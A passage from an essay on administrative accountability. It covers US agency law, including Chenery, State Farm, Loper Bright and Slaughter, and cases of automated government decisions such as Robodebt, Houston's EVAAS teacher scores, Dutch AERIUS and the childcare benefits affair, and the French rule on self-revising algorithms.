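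The courts resisted at first. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never clearly given the commission power to set rates, and Congress had to pass new laws to grant it. By 1913 the judges had accepted a compromise in which they checked whether the commission had followed a fair procedure and had enough evidence in its record, but not whether the rate was wise. In 1946 Congress gave agencies a general code of procedure, the Administrative Procedure Act, and later statutes and court decisions added to it. The annual fine-dust limit, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered in 2024 from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air, shows how the main devices work.

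The EPA could do this only because Congress had told it to set such limits and how to choose them. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to include an "intelligible principle", a standard that guides the agency's choice, when it delegates. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set the limit needed to protect public health, with an adequate margin of safety. In 2001 the Court held that this standard was clear enough and that it barred the agency from considering the cost of compliance when setting the limit.

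A guiding principle reduces political blindness. The woman with asthma now has a reason to expect decisions she would agree with. The foundry owner learns that his worry about jobs won't count at this stage and that he has to take it to Congress rather than the EPA. How well a principle does this depends on its wording, and Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) gives some much vaguer examples. One law lets an agency ban "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and another lets an agency license broadcasters according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Few citizens could predict from these words what either agency would do.

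Before changing most rules, an agency must publish its proposal, let anyone comment on it, consider the comments and respond to the important ones. This "notice and comment" procedure reduces informational blindness, because people can find out what the agency intends and which studies it relies on. It can also reduce political blindness a little, since an agency that has to answer the foundry owner's letter in public shows how it regards people like him. But agencies do not count comments as votes, and an agency may learn less from a hundred thousand copies of a form letter than from one trade association's well-paid statistician.

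The agency also keeps an administrative record of the evidence and reasons it had when it decided. Courts normally judge the decision on that record, so an agency can't defend a weak rule by producing a better study after someone sues. Few citizens will read the record for the fine-dust rule, but university epidemiologists, environmental groups and industry consultants will, and they have an interest in publicizing any flaws they find. The record therefore reduces informational blindness mainly for people who already know the subject, and the rest of the public benefits if one of them speaks up.

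### Reasons given at the time

An agency's record contains thousands of pages of evidence, and a lawyer could find support in it for many different decisions. American courts therefore judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave when making it. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, which reached the Supreme Court twice.

The managers of a utility company bought shares in it during a reorganisation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to approve. The SEC refused to let them profit from the shares, citing old court decisions about the duties of people who manage other people's money. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the SEC's order. The agency's lawyers also offered a justification based on its experience with company reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider it because the SEC hadn't given that reason when it made the order.

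The case went back to the agency, which reached the same result but this time gave its own experience as the reason. The Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, quoting "The more you explain it, the more I don't understand it," a line he credited to Mark Twain.

The *Chenery* rule serves a purpose, though the managers might reasonably have wondered what they gained from four more years of litigation. If an agency's lawyers could invent reasons after a decision, nobody could have challenged those reasons while the decision was still open, and the officials responsible might never have considered them. The rule reduces informational blindness only about the agency's stated reasons for acting. It also helps with political blindness whenever those reasons show what the agency was willing to sacrifice, and for whom.

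Reasons given at the time can still be false. In 2019 the Supreme Court considered the Commerce Department's plan to add a citizenship question to the national census. The department said it wanted the data to help enforce voting rights law. Evidence of how officials had reached the decision did not match that explanation, and the Court concluded that the official reason seemed contrived. Some of that evidence came from outside the record the department had first supplied. A court that had read only the department's stated reasons would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

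### Taking a hard look

Judges also ask whether an agency's reasons make sense. They call this "hard look" review, and the leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned seat belts.

In the 1970s the federal government decided to require new cars to have either airbags or belts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new president, the traffic safety agency cancelled the requirement before it took effect. Carmakers planned to install automatic belts in nearly all their cars, most of which would be easy to detach. The agency reasoned that many drivers would detach the belts, so the rule would cost a great deal and might save few lives.

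The justices unanimously rejected this. Even if the agency was right about the belts, it could have required airbags, an option it had not discussed. A majority also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. It hadn't considered how much difference it might make that an automatic belt stays fastened unless the driver detaches it, while an ordinary belt has to be buckled each time.

According to *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. Its decision fails if it relied on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A decision can also fail if it is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could explain it.

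A judge could see the gap in the agency's reasoning without knowing how to build an airbag. Hard look review works best on this kind of mistake, where the reasoning lacks something an intelligent outsider would expect to find. The review reduces reflective blindness, because citizens who never read the decision have better reason to trust an agency that must defend its reasoning to an independent judge. It is much less useful when the mistake is hidden in the choice of a statistical model, because a judge who can't evaluate the model can only ask whether the agency explained it and answered critics.

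There is also a democratic case against courts reviewing agency decisions too strictly. Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with the majority about the seat belts, wrote that a change of government after an election is a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reconsider its policies. He has a point, since voters who elect a president who promised less regulation are entitled to expect it. But under the majority's approach in *State Farm*, a new government can still cancel a rule as long as it deals with the evidence and the obvious alternatives.

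### The price of checking

Caputo thinks these devices have solved what he calls the "capability-accountability trap" by creating another problem. Governments need sophisticated agencies to deal with new technologies, but the more sophisticated an agency becomes, the harder it is for judges, legislators and voters to understand. Making an agency simple enough for them to follow can make it worse at its job.

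He says an agency has "scrutability" if overseers can follow what it does. *Decisional* scrutability means outsiders can understand the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision, and *responsibility* scrutability means they can identify who is answerable for it. An agency can have either without the other. When a minister announces a decision on television but refuses to explain it, everyone knows who is responsible. A long and honest report may explain a decision well but pass through so many committees that nobody can say who made the choice.

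Caputo argues that as agencies' work became more technical, judges could not check its substance, so they increasingly checked whether the agency had followed procedure by holding the hearing, keeping the record and answering the comments. When they did review substance, they often asked whether the decision was plausible rather than whether it was correct. Agencies responded by writing longer explanations to protect themselves in court.

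Caputo illustrates the burden of making rules open to scrutiny with the EPA's fine-dust rule, which took three years and 700,000 comments to change one number. The Administrative Procedure Act requires a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but the EPA's was 200 pages long. Caputo calls the accumulated delay, expense and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax" on the public.

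His complaint is persuasive, but the example doesn't show how much of the effort was wasted. The number affects the lungs of everyone in the country and the costs of thousands of businesses, so three years might be a reasonable time to examine the evidence. A short statement would have been easier to read but harder to test. To judge whether the effort was excessive, one would need to know how many mistakes the comments and the threat of litigation prevented, and nobody records the errors an agency avoided because it expected a lawsuit.

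The 200 pages show that a decision can become easier to review but harder for ordinary people to understand. A court can work through them with the help of each side's lawyers, but the woman with asthma probably can't. If she wants to know why the limit is 9 rather than 8, somebody will have to write her a shorter explanation.

### *Loper Bright* and the meaning of the law

In 2024, the Supreme Court changed who makes some of these decisions. Since 1984, judges had followed a doctrine named after the case *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which required courts to accept the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the law differently. Caputo reports that Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, admitted during the Court's deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

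*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this practice. Herring fishermen objected to a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. The agency thought an unclear fisheries law allowed the charge. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still consider the agency's view, and they must respect any discretion Congress has given it. The ruling leaves hard look review in place for agencies' factual findings and policy choices. The EPA's choice of 9 micrograms is mostly a decision of that kind, so *Loper Bright* affects it less than it affects disputes about what the Clean Air Act allows.

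The ruling can be defended as a means of accountability because an agency should not decide the limits of its own power. Under *Chevron*, the meaning of an ambiguous statute could reverse from one president to the next without a vote in Congress, so citizens could not rely on their reading of the law. If judges settle the meaning, legislators know what they have enacted, and people who dislike it know they have to change the statute. This should reduce political blindness, at least when the statute has a definite meaning.

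In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that many supposedly legal questions are really scientific or practical ones. One of her examples was a law that treats "proteins" differently from other medical products. Somebody has to decide how long a chain of amino acids must be to count as a protein, and a dictionary won't help much. In such cases, *Loper Bright* moves the decision from an unelected specialist to a judge who isn't an expert and whom voters can't remove either. The judge will probably write a clearer opinion, but it may be clear only because she has missed what makes the question difficult.

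### *Slaughter* and the power to fire

The other change concerns who can dismiss the experts. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had made the FTC somewhat independent of the president. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of whom may belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these, and told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

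On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to do this. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from removal without cause. The same reasoning probably applies to many other agencies. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) mentions those that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

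Chief Justice John Roberts argues that the ruling increases accountability. He says that spreading power among many officials also spreads responsibility. When the president controls the agencies, people know whom to thank for good decisions and whom to vote out for bad ones. Roberts also doubts that independent agencies were ever independent of politics. He says they often became more obedient to Congress once they were free of the president's control.

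Gorsuch supports this with the story of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who apparently owed his job less to technical skill than to party loyalty and his connections with the timber industry, which the FTC had recently investigated. Franklin Roosevelt fired him because he wanted someone who supported the New Deal. Gorsuch adds that even technical experts nearly always have to choose between competing values when they make policy. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an expert commission merely applies science, and it is close to Lafont's worry. If commissioners have to choose between values, citizens need some reason to expect those choices to reflect their own values.

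Presidential control, however, makes expert agencies only roughly accountable to voters. Voters choose a president every four years on the basis of wars, prices, immigration and much else. A voter can't support his policy on mergers while rejecting his policy on toy safety. A president in his second term can't stand again, so voters can't punish him personally. Gorsuch agrees with the result but concedes that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He worries that presidents will now control the broad powers to make rules and judge disputes that Congress gave to agencies it thought were independent. He wants the courts to return those powers to Congress and the judges, which would leave expert agencies with much less to decide.

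Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent defends the protection from removal that Congress has been giving commissions since it created the railway commission in 1887. She argues that some decisions should depend on judgment and expertise as well as on who is in office. She relies on the 1935 decision's observation that officials can't be expected to stay independent of someone who can fire them at will. For example, an FTC commissioner investigating a friend of the president now has a reason to stop, because the president could fire the commissioner for continuing.

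The ruling improved only one of the two kinds of scrutability. It made responsibility clearer, since a president can no longer say that he disagreed with an agency but couldn't do anything about it. It did not help anyone understand why an agency reached a particular decision, and may have made this harder. When a commission includes members of both parties, those in the minority can publish dissents, which give outsiders an informed list of weaknesses to look for. According to Sotomayor, the FTC had only two commissioners left at the time of the ruling, both Republicans. The ruling also lets a president fire a commissioner without giving a reason that a court can examine.

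The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural laws such as the Administrative Procedure Act, so an agency that answers to the president must still invite comments, keep a record and explain its decisions. Congress could add further requirements, such as a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a majority large enough to need a vote from the other party. Either would give outsiders more protection, but it would also slow decisions and sometimes prevent them.

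But the quality of a record depends on the people who write it. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language is "exceptionally broad" and includes no exception for the civil service, although other precedents still protect government employees. If a president could fire the scientists who prepare a record as easily as the commissioners who sign the decision, some scientists would probably leave out findings he wouldn't like. A court reviewing the record might never learn that anything was missing.

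Caputo treats both rulings as part of one project, in which the Court moves authority to people and institutions whose responsibility is easy to see. He thinks the justices have diagnosed the problem correctly but chosen the wrong remedy, because they are weakening expert government just as it faces harder problems. He proposes making complex decisions easier to understand, partly by using AI with proper records and audits. Caputo also has to explain why the Court sometimes still defers to agencies. In 2025, for example, it told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews of new projects. He answers that deference made government simpler in that case. This is plausible, but a theory that counts both deference and its withdrawal as attempts at simplicity is difficult to prove wrong. Party politics and the justices' views of the Constitution may explain the Court's decisions equally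 well.

### A central bank with a published target

The *Slaughter* majority left the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, out of its ruling. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors. The Congressional Research Service describes the Cook decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case.

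Britain also has an independent central bank, but it relies much less on judges to keep the bank accountable. Since 1997 the government has set the Bank of England an inflation target, now 2%, and a committee of nine has chosen the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. The committee publishes its votes and the minutes of its meetings. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to write a public letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank is doing about it and how long that should take. Members of parliament also question the committee in public.

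The 2% inflation target serves as an intelligible principle, and it is far more precise than "public convenience, interest, or necessity". It reduces political blindness because an elected minister chose it, so a citizen who would accept higher inflation in return for more jobs knows to complain to the minister. It also reduces reflective blindness, because people who can't follow the Bank's economic models can still compare inflation with 2% and decide how far to trust the Bank next time. The drivers and passengers in the *State Farm* case had no such number and depended on judges to find the gap in the agency's reasoning.

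But a missed target doesn't prove that the experts made a mistake. British inflation passed 11% in October 2022. In his letters, the governor pointed to energy prices, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up, while his critics said the Bank had been too slow to raise interest rates. Both explanations could be partly true, and the inflation figure alone couldn't show how much of the rise was the Bank's fault. The Bank asked another expert, the former Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke, to review its forecasting. In 2024 he reported serious problems, including out-of-date software.

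A published target is also possible only where one measurable figure can capture most of what politicians want. Inflation roughly meets this condition. A vaccine panel could promise to minimise deaths, but that target would already decide the argument between care homes and schools, and the teacher might reasonably ask who had agreed to it.

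## The difference between an understandable decision and a reviewable one

The American fine-dust rule shows that a government can let courts review a decision without making it easy for most people to understand.

Whether a decision is understandable or reviewable depends on who is trying to understand or review it. A decision is *understandable* to a person if she can grasp why it is right or wrong, and judge a similar case, with the information, time and training she has. It is *reviewable* by a person or body that can reconstruct it and test it against a standard, and has the authority to change it. For example, a tax formula may be clear to an accountant but baffling to the shopkeeper who pays the tax. Similarly, a tribunal may have the power to cancel one person's debt but not to change the policy that produced it.

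A decision can be understandable without being reviewable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a law rejects every claim that arrives after 30 June and allows no appeal. A woman whose claim arrives on 1 July knows exactly why it was rejected and could decide the next late claim herself, but nobody can change the result.

A person can review a drug test result without understanding how the test works, as long as the sample is kept. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas discusses a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. If the laboratory had kept the samples, a hearing officer who knew no chemistry could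 have ordered a second test and reinstated the controllers if it came back clean.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic that was easy to check, yet it ran for years. The government began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Many of these benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the income figures the tax office received from employers often covered much longer periods. The government's software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

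For example, a worker might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefit. The software divides her annual income of A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, including those she spent on benefit.

Suppose, to simplify such rules, that her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. On the averaged figures, she earned A$400 above that threshold in each of 13 fortnights, so the department appears to have overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The department also charged a 10% "recovery fee", so it would demand A$2,860 even though she owes nothing.

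The annual total is accurate and the division is correct. The mistake is to assume she earned the same amount all year. According to an Austaxpolicy article based on a report for the public inquiry into the scheme, this is unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time jobs, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined the largest and most likely discrepancies, often by asking the employer for details. Under the new scheme, the department gave the recipient an income figure and left her to disprove it, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then led the tribunal that heard appeals. Almost anyone who was told the method could understand it, but a recipient who had only a letter and a figure might not know what the method was.

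Government lawyers understood the averaging method. The Law Society Journal reports that the Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. Kyrou, who treats the two departments as one, describes similar advice from in-house lawyers in December. The government went ahead with the scheme without changing the law.

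### What happened to 431 rulings

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which looked at each debt afresh. According to Kyrou, 431 of its first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the legal basis for averaging, while about 114 accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. The tribunal therefore doubted the method in about four out of five of these decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, explained why these decisions had so little effect.

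This was largely because the department could keep its defeats private. First-tier hearings were closed to the public, normally with only the recipient present, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. It usually published second-tier decisions, but a case reached the second tier only if one side asked for another review. A recipient who had won had no reason to ask, and the department never did.

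In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, put several legal questions to the department and invited it to a hearing. Nobody from the department came, and its written submissions ignored two of his questions. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge him, but it carried on averaging. It also did not tell the tribunal about his ruling in later cases, although its duties as a litigant required it to.

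According to the Goulburn Post, Carney gave evidence that, during his long career at the tribunal, the department commonly "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy. A May 2018 recommendation suggests why it did not do so here. It advised against challenging one adverse decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The rulings also did not reach the people who could have acted on them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). The department's secretary, its most senior official, had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the secretary about the adverse ones. The Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that could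 have looked for a pattern across the cases, had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" (quoted in *Like reading your own obituary*, The Canberra Times).

Robodebt was partly reviewable. The tribunal could review each debt, and when it did, it reconstructed the calculation, tested it against the statute and set the debt aside. But it had no power to end the scheme itself, which was a policy decision. The Federal Court could rule publicly on the method, but only after somebody brought a case. In November 2019 the government conceded in that court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had calculated by averaging, and it closed the scheme in June 2020. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

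The Royal Commission could reconstruct the scheme in great detail from over 958,000 government documents and the evidence of 115 witnesses, as Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records. By then the scheme had ended, and the Commission could only make recommendations.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of these, some only in principle. In 2024, a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. The new tribunal must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members normally have to consider in similar cases.

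Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. This is plausible, but he concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling from the senior panel. An agency that settles every case that threatens its policy gives up only the debt in each case and can keep applying the policy. The duty to report patterns may therefore be more useful than the panel, because an agency can't avoid it as easily by settling individual cases.

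### A score that nobody in Houston could check

A tribunal could recalculate the debts of Robodebt's victims, but nobody in Houston's school district could recalculate the ratings it gave many of its teachers between 2011 and 2015. The ratings came from EVAAS, a statistical program owned by the company SAS. The program compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the average across Texas, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty.

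If a teacher's students fell 3 points short of average growth and the standard error was 1.5, her index was −3 ÷ 1.5 = −2. This earned the rating "below", while anything lower was "well below". One expert in the case said there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but that difference could change a teacher's rating.

For several years the student performance rating counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether they met this goal. At least four teachers received letters that gave lack of student progress or low value-added scores as grounds for dismissal.

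The general idea of the score is easy to explain, but a teacher had no way to find out why hers was −2.01 or whether it was correct. SAS kept its equations and code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so, and it admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, although he saw far more of the code than any teacher could.

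The district would not have promptly corrected even a proven mistake. Each teacher's score depended on everyone else's, so changing one meant paying SAS to recalculate the scores for the whole district, which might alter other teachers' ratings.

Some statisticians at SAS could probably understand the scores, but the teachers and their employer could not, and no one with authority over a teacher's job could properly review them. The district argued that a hearing officer was free to disregard the score. The judge, Stephen Smith, thought it "beggars belief" that an officer would do so, given the district's policy of removing teachers with low scores.

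Nine teachers and their union sued, and in May 2017 Smith allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go ahead. He relied on the case of the air traffic controllers, but thought the teachers had a stronger argument in one respect, since a laboratory can retest a urine sample but nobody outside SAS could verify a score. The district objected that the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep them, but said that a public body should give up a policy if the secret algorithm behind it prevents a fair hearing.

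The teachers lost all their other claims. They had argued, among other things, that the scores were too unreliable and biased to be a rational measure of teaching. Education Week (2017) mentions the risk to teachers whose students are high-achieving or learning English. Smith replied that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results.

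He therefore separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers were entitled to check the calculation, but they had very little chance of persuading a court to reject the measure. Publishing the formula would have satisfied the procedural ruling even if the formula was a poor guide to who should keep their job.

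The ruling is also less authoritative than its frequent citation suggests. Smith decided only that the procedural claim could continue, and the parties settled that October before trial. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Austrian case about credit scoring, that a company can't refuse to explain an automated decision to the person it affects simply by citing trade secrets. The company must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A reviewer can then check the calculation even if the person never gets the code.

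### An order to publish

Dutch judges had already gone further when the government itself made the decision. Nitrogen from farms and traffic damages heaths and peat bogs, so Dutch farmers often needed a permit to build or expand near protected areas. The Raad van State (2017), or Council of State, explains in a ruling on permits for six farms that national rules required farmers and the authorities to calculate the nitrogen with a program called AERIUS Calculator. A project that added no more than 1 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year, about 14 grams, could usually go ahead without a permit. This threshold fell to 0.05 mol once a protected area had almost used up its allowance.

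The figure produced by the AERIUS program could largely settle whether a farmer got his permit, so an environmental group contesting the permit had to contest the figure. The Council of State found that AERIUS was not open enough for this. According to Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, it held that a public body must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision fully, in good time and on its own initiative. The last requirement is important because an objector can only ask for information she knows exists, and she may have only a few weeks to appeal.

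The RIVM, the public health institute that took over managing AERIUS, had found that the program worked correctly. That finding may well be right, and it is more than Houston had, but it doesn't help an objector who suspects that somebody entered the wrong number of cows.

After publication, the Council of State could review an AERIUS calculation because the environmental group's experts could show the judges which parts to examine. The model of how nitrogen travels through the air was still understandable mainly to specialists. A farmer could check the details of his own barn, but he probably couldn't predict the program's result for his neighbour's barn.

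Later rulings have extended the publication rule. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied it to computer-assisted valuations of homes for tax. The Council of State struck down the nitrogen programme in May 2019, after advice from the EU's Court of Justice, because the authorities were granting permits based on future improvements to nature that they couldn't be sure of. The judges didn't need to understand the software to see this problem. AERIUS itself remained in use.

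### Which check failed first in the Dutch benefits affair

While the Council of State was making AERIUS open to scrutiny, it was also upholding repayment demands that ruined many families. Dutch parents can receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. For years the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance from parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share. A family that had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it because a receipt for €200 was missing. Officials also wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

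From 2013, the authority selected applications for checking with a statistical model trained on earlier cases. For several years, one of the model's factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications, but nobody told the official why the model had picked them.

The earliest failures in the affair did not involve an algorithm, although people often describe it as an algorithm scandal. Parliament passed the main law on such allowances in 2005 without a general hardship clause, which would have let officials reduce an absurd repayment. The tax authority interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay everything, and the Council of State accepted this interpretation until October 2019, when it decided that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead.

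The legislature's check failed first, then the agency's, and then the court's. The model made things worse by directing more investigations at people without Dutch citizenship, who then faced the same harsh rule.

The repayment rule was understandable to officials and judges. It was also reviewable, because the Council of State had the authority, the facts and a legal standard to judge it by. Yet for years the Council reached the wrong result. A reviewable decision can be corrected, but the reviewer may share the decision-maker's mistake.

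But neither the parents nor the officials could understand the model's selections, and parents had no formal decision to appeal, because the model officially only chose whom to check. Parents could contest the repayment demand that followed, but this would not reveal that their nationality had helped to trigger the investigation.

Outsiders did notice that something was wrong. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families, most of whom waited years for it. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month.

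### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

France has a constitutional ruling on models that learn, though it would not have stopped the Dutch model. In 2018 the French parliament made it easier for public bodies to base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm. Opponents said some algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so an agency might not know the rules behind its own decisions. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but only because of the safeguards attached to it.

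An agency that relies solely on an algorithm must say so in the decision and, on request, give the person affected the algorithm's main characteristics. If certain official secrets prevent this, the agency can't rely solely on the algorithm. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever hears that appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm either. A judge can also demand the algorithm's characteristics. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

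The Conseil added that the agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to her. It concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

Suppose a benefits office trains a model on last year's claims, tests it and then leaves it unchanged. The model learned its rules from data but does not revise them in use, so the ban on self-revision doesn't apply. If the model instead adjusts itself every night using that day's claims, a woman refused on Tuesday may have been judged by a different rule than her neighbour was on Monday, and nobody at the office may know what changed. The office could use such a model on its own only if someone there controlled and validated the changes.

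The unchanged model might still fail the duty to explain. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale with almost the same wording had a broader purpose than banning nightly updates: its sponsors wanted to stop agencies from relying solely on algorithms they could not explain, and gave deep learning as an example. French law therefore requires a decision to be both reviewable and understandable. The appeal and the judge's powers help make it reviewable, and the duty to explain is supposed to make it understandable to the person it affects.

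The rule's main weakness is that it covers only decisions based *solely* on an algorithm. The Dutch model selected files for an official to examine, so the rule would not have covered it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in data protection law in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a court applied this reasoning to a caseworker who accepts nearly every recommendation, her signature alone would not exempt the system.

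The 2018 decision still stands as a precedent. In the file for a later case, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) listed it among its rulings on algorithms. Its practical effect is less clear. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), an empirical study, argues that the French right to information about algorithms is ineffective and observes that one hears little about people contesting automated decisions. A case about the family benefits agency's risk score was then pending before France's highest administrative court.

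### Whether an opaque model can be reviewable

The French duty to explain would exclude some models that perform very well. For example, an agency might use a deep neural network to decide benefit claims, and keep every version of the network and a copy of the information behind each decision. In a test on 10,000 old claims whose correct outcomes were known, the network decided 9,700 correctly. The duty would still exclude this network, because nobody can say why it refuses a particular claim.

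Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, give the best case that a decision can be reviewable even when the model behind it is opaque. They start from English administrative law, in which judges mostly ask whether a public body followed a proper process and seldom whether it reached the best answer. For example, an official must consider everything relevant to a decision and nothing irrelevant. To check this, a judge could look at which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on and what information the agency entered about the claimant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the judge could do all this without understanding how the model works inside.

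They also think that explanations of a model can distract people from more important mistakes. The problem may be the agency's purpose in using the model, or an assumption somebody made before the model existed. Robodebt supports this view, since the worst mistake there was to assume steady earnings, and a perfect explanation of the software would only have repeated that assumption. Nobody can look inside a caseworker's head either, but tribunals have long overturned caseworkers' decisions.

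The case against starts with the network's test, in which it was wrong about 300 of the 10,000 claims. If it now refuses a woman's claim, its overall accuracy is a reason to think the refusal is probably right, but she can't use that accuracy to show that her claim is one of the exceptions. Running the network again won't help, because the same version will normally repeat the mistake when given the same information. The second drug test is useful because it measures the urine again, and whether the urine contains cocaine is a matter of fact.

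Knowing which factors went into a network also doesn't reveal what it did with them. Even if designers leave out maternity leave, the network may still penalise women who took it because it has learned to mark down gaps in employment. Cobbe and colleagues recognise this problem, and would let reviewers examine the inferences a model draws. But if nobody can work out what those inferences are, a judge can't tell whether the network relied on something irrelevant. They also accept that an account of a decision is meaningful only if the people receiving it can understand it and engage with it critically. Their reviewer therefore has to understand the evidence about the network, even if she doesn't understand the network itself.

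Whether a decision can be reviewed depends largely on what the reviewer is allowed to do. If a tribunal can decide the claim afresh, the network's opacity is not a great obstacle. For the claimant who had been on maternity leave, her employer's letter would be enough. The refusal of her claim is reviewable because there is independent evidence about the facts and the tribunal has the power to act on it. The tribunal could also remove the months of leave from her record and run the network again. If the network then approved the claim, the tribunal would know that the leave had mattered in her case, but not how the network treats other people.

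A risk score for child abuse is much harder to review in this way, because it predicts something that may never happen and no letter can show that the prediction is wrong. A tribunal can correct a false entry in the family's file. It can also form its own opinion of the danger, but it has no further test to show whether that opinion or the score is more accurate. Houston's teachers would have had the same difficulty even with full access to the code, because there is no agreed way to measure again how good a teacher is.

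A court that may check only the agency's reasoning is in the weakest position. Under *State Farm*, an American agency must connect the facts it found with the choice it made. An accuracy of 97% may justify choosing this network over another, or over caseworkers who make more mistakes, and a court can review that choice without looking inside the network. But the accuracy figure doesn't connect the facts of the woman's life with the refusal of her claim.

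## Explanations for the people affected and for the public

An agency can explain to a claimant in different ways how the facts of her life led to its refusal. An explanation that helps her reapply may not help her appeal, and explanations written for either purpose may not help a voter judge whether the system treats people fairly.

### Four explanations of one refusal

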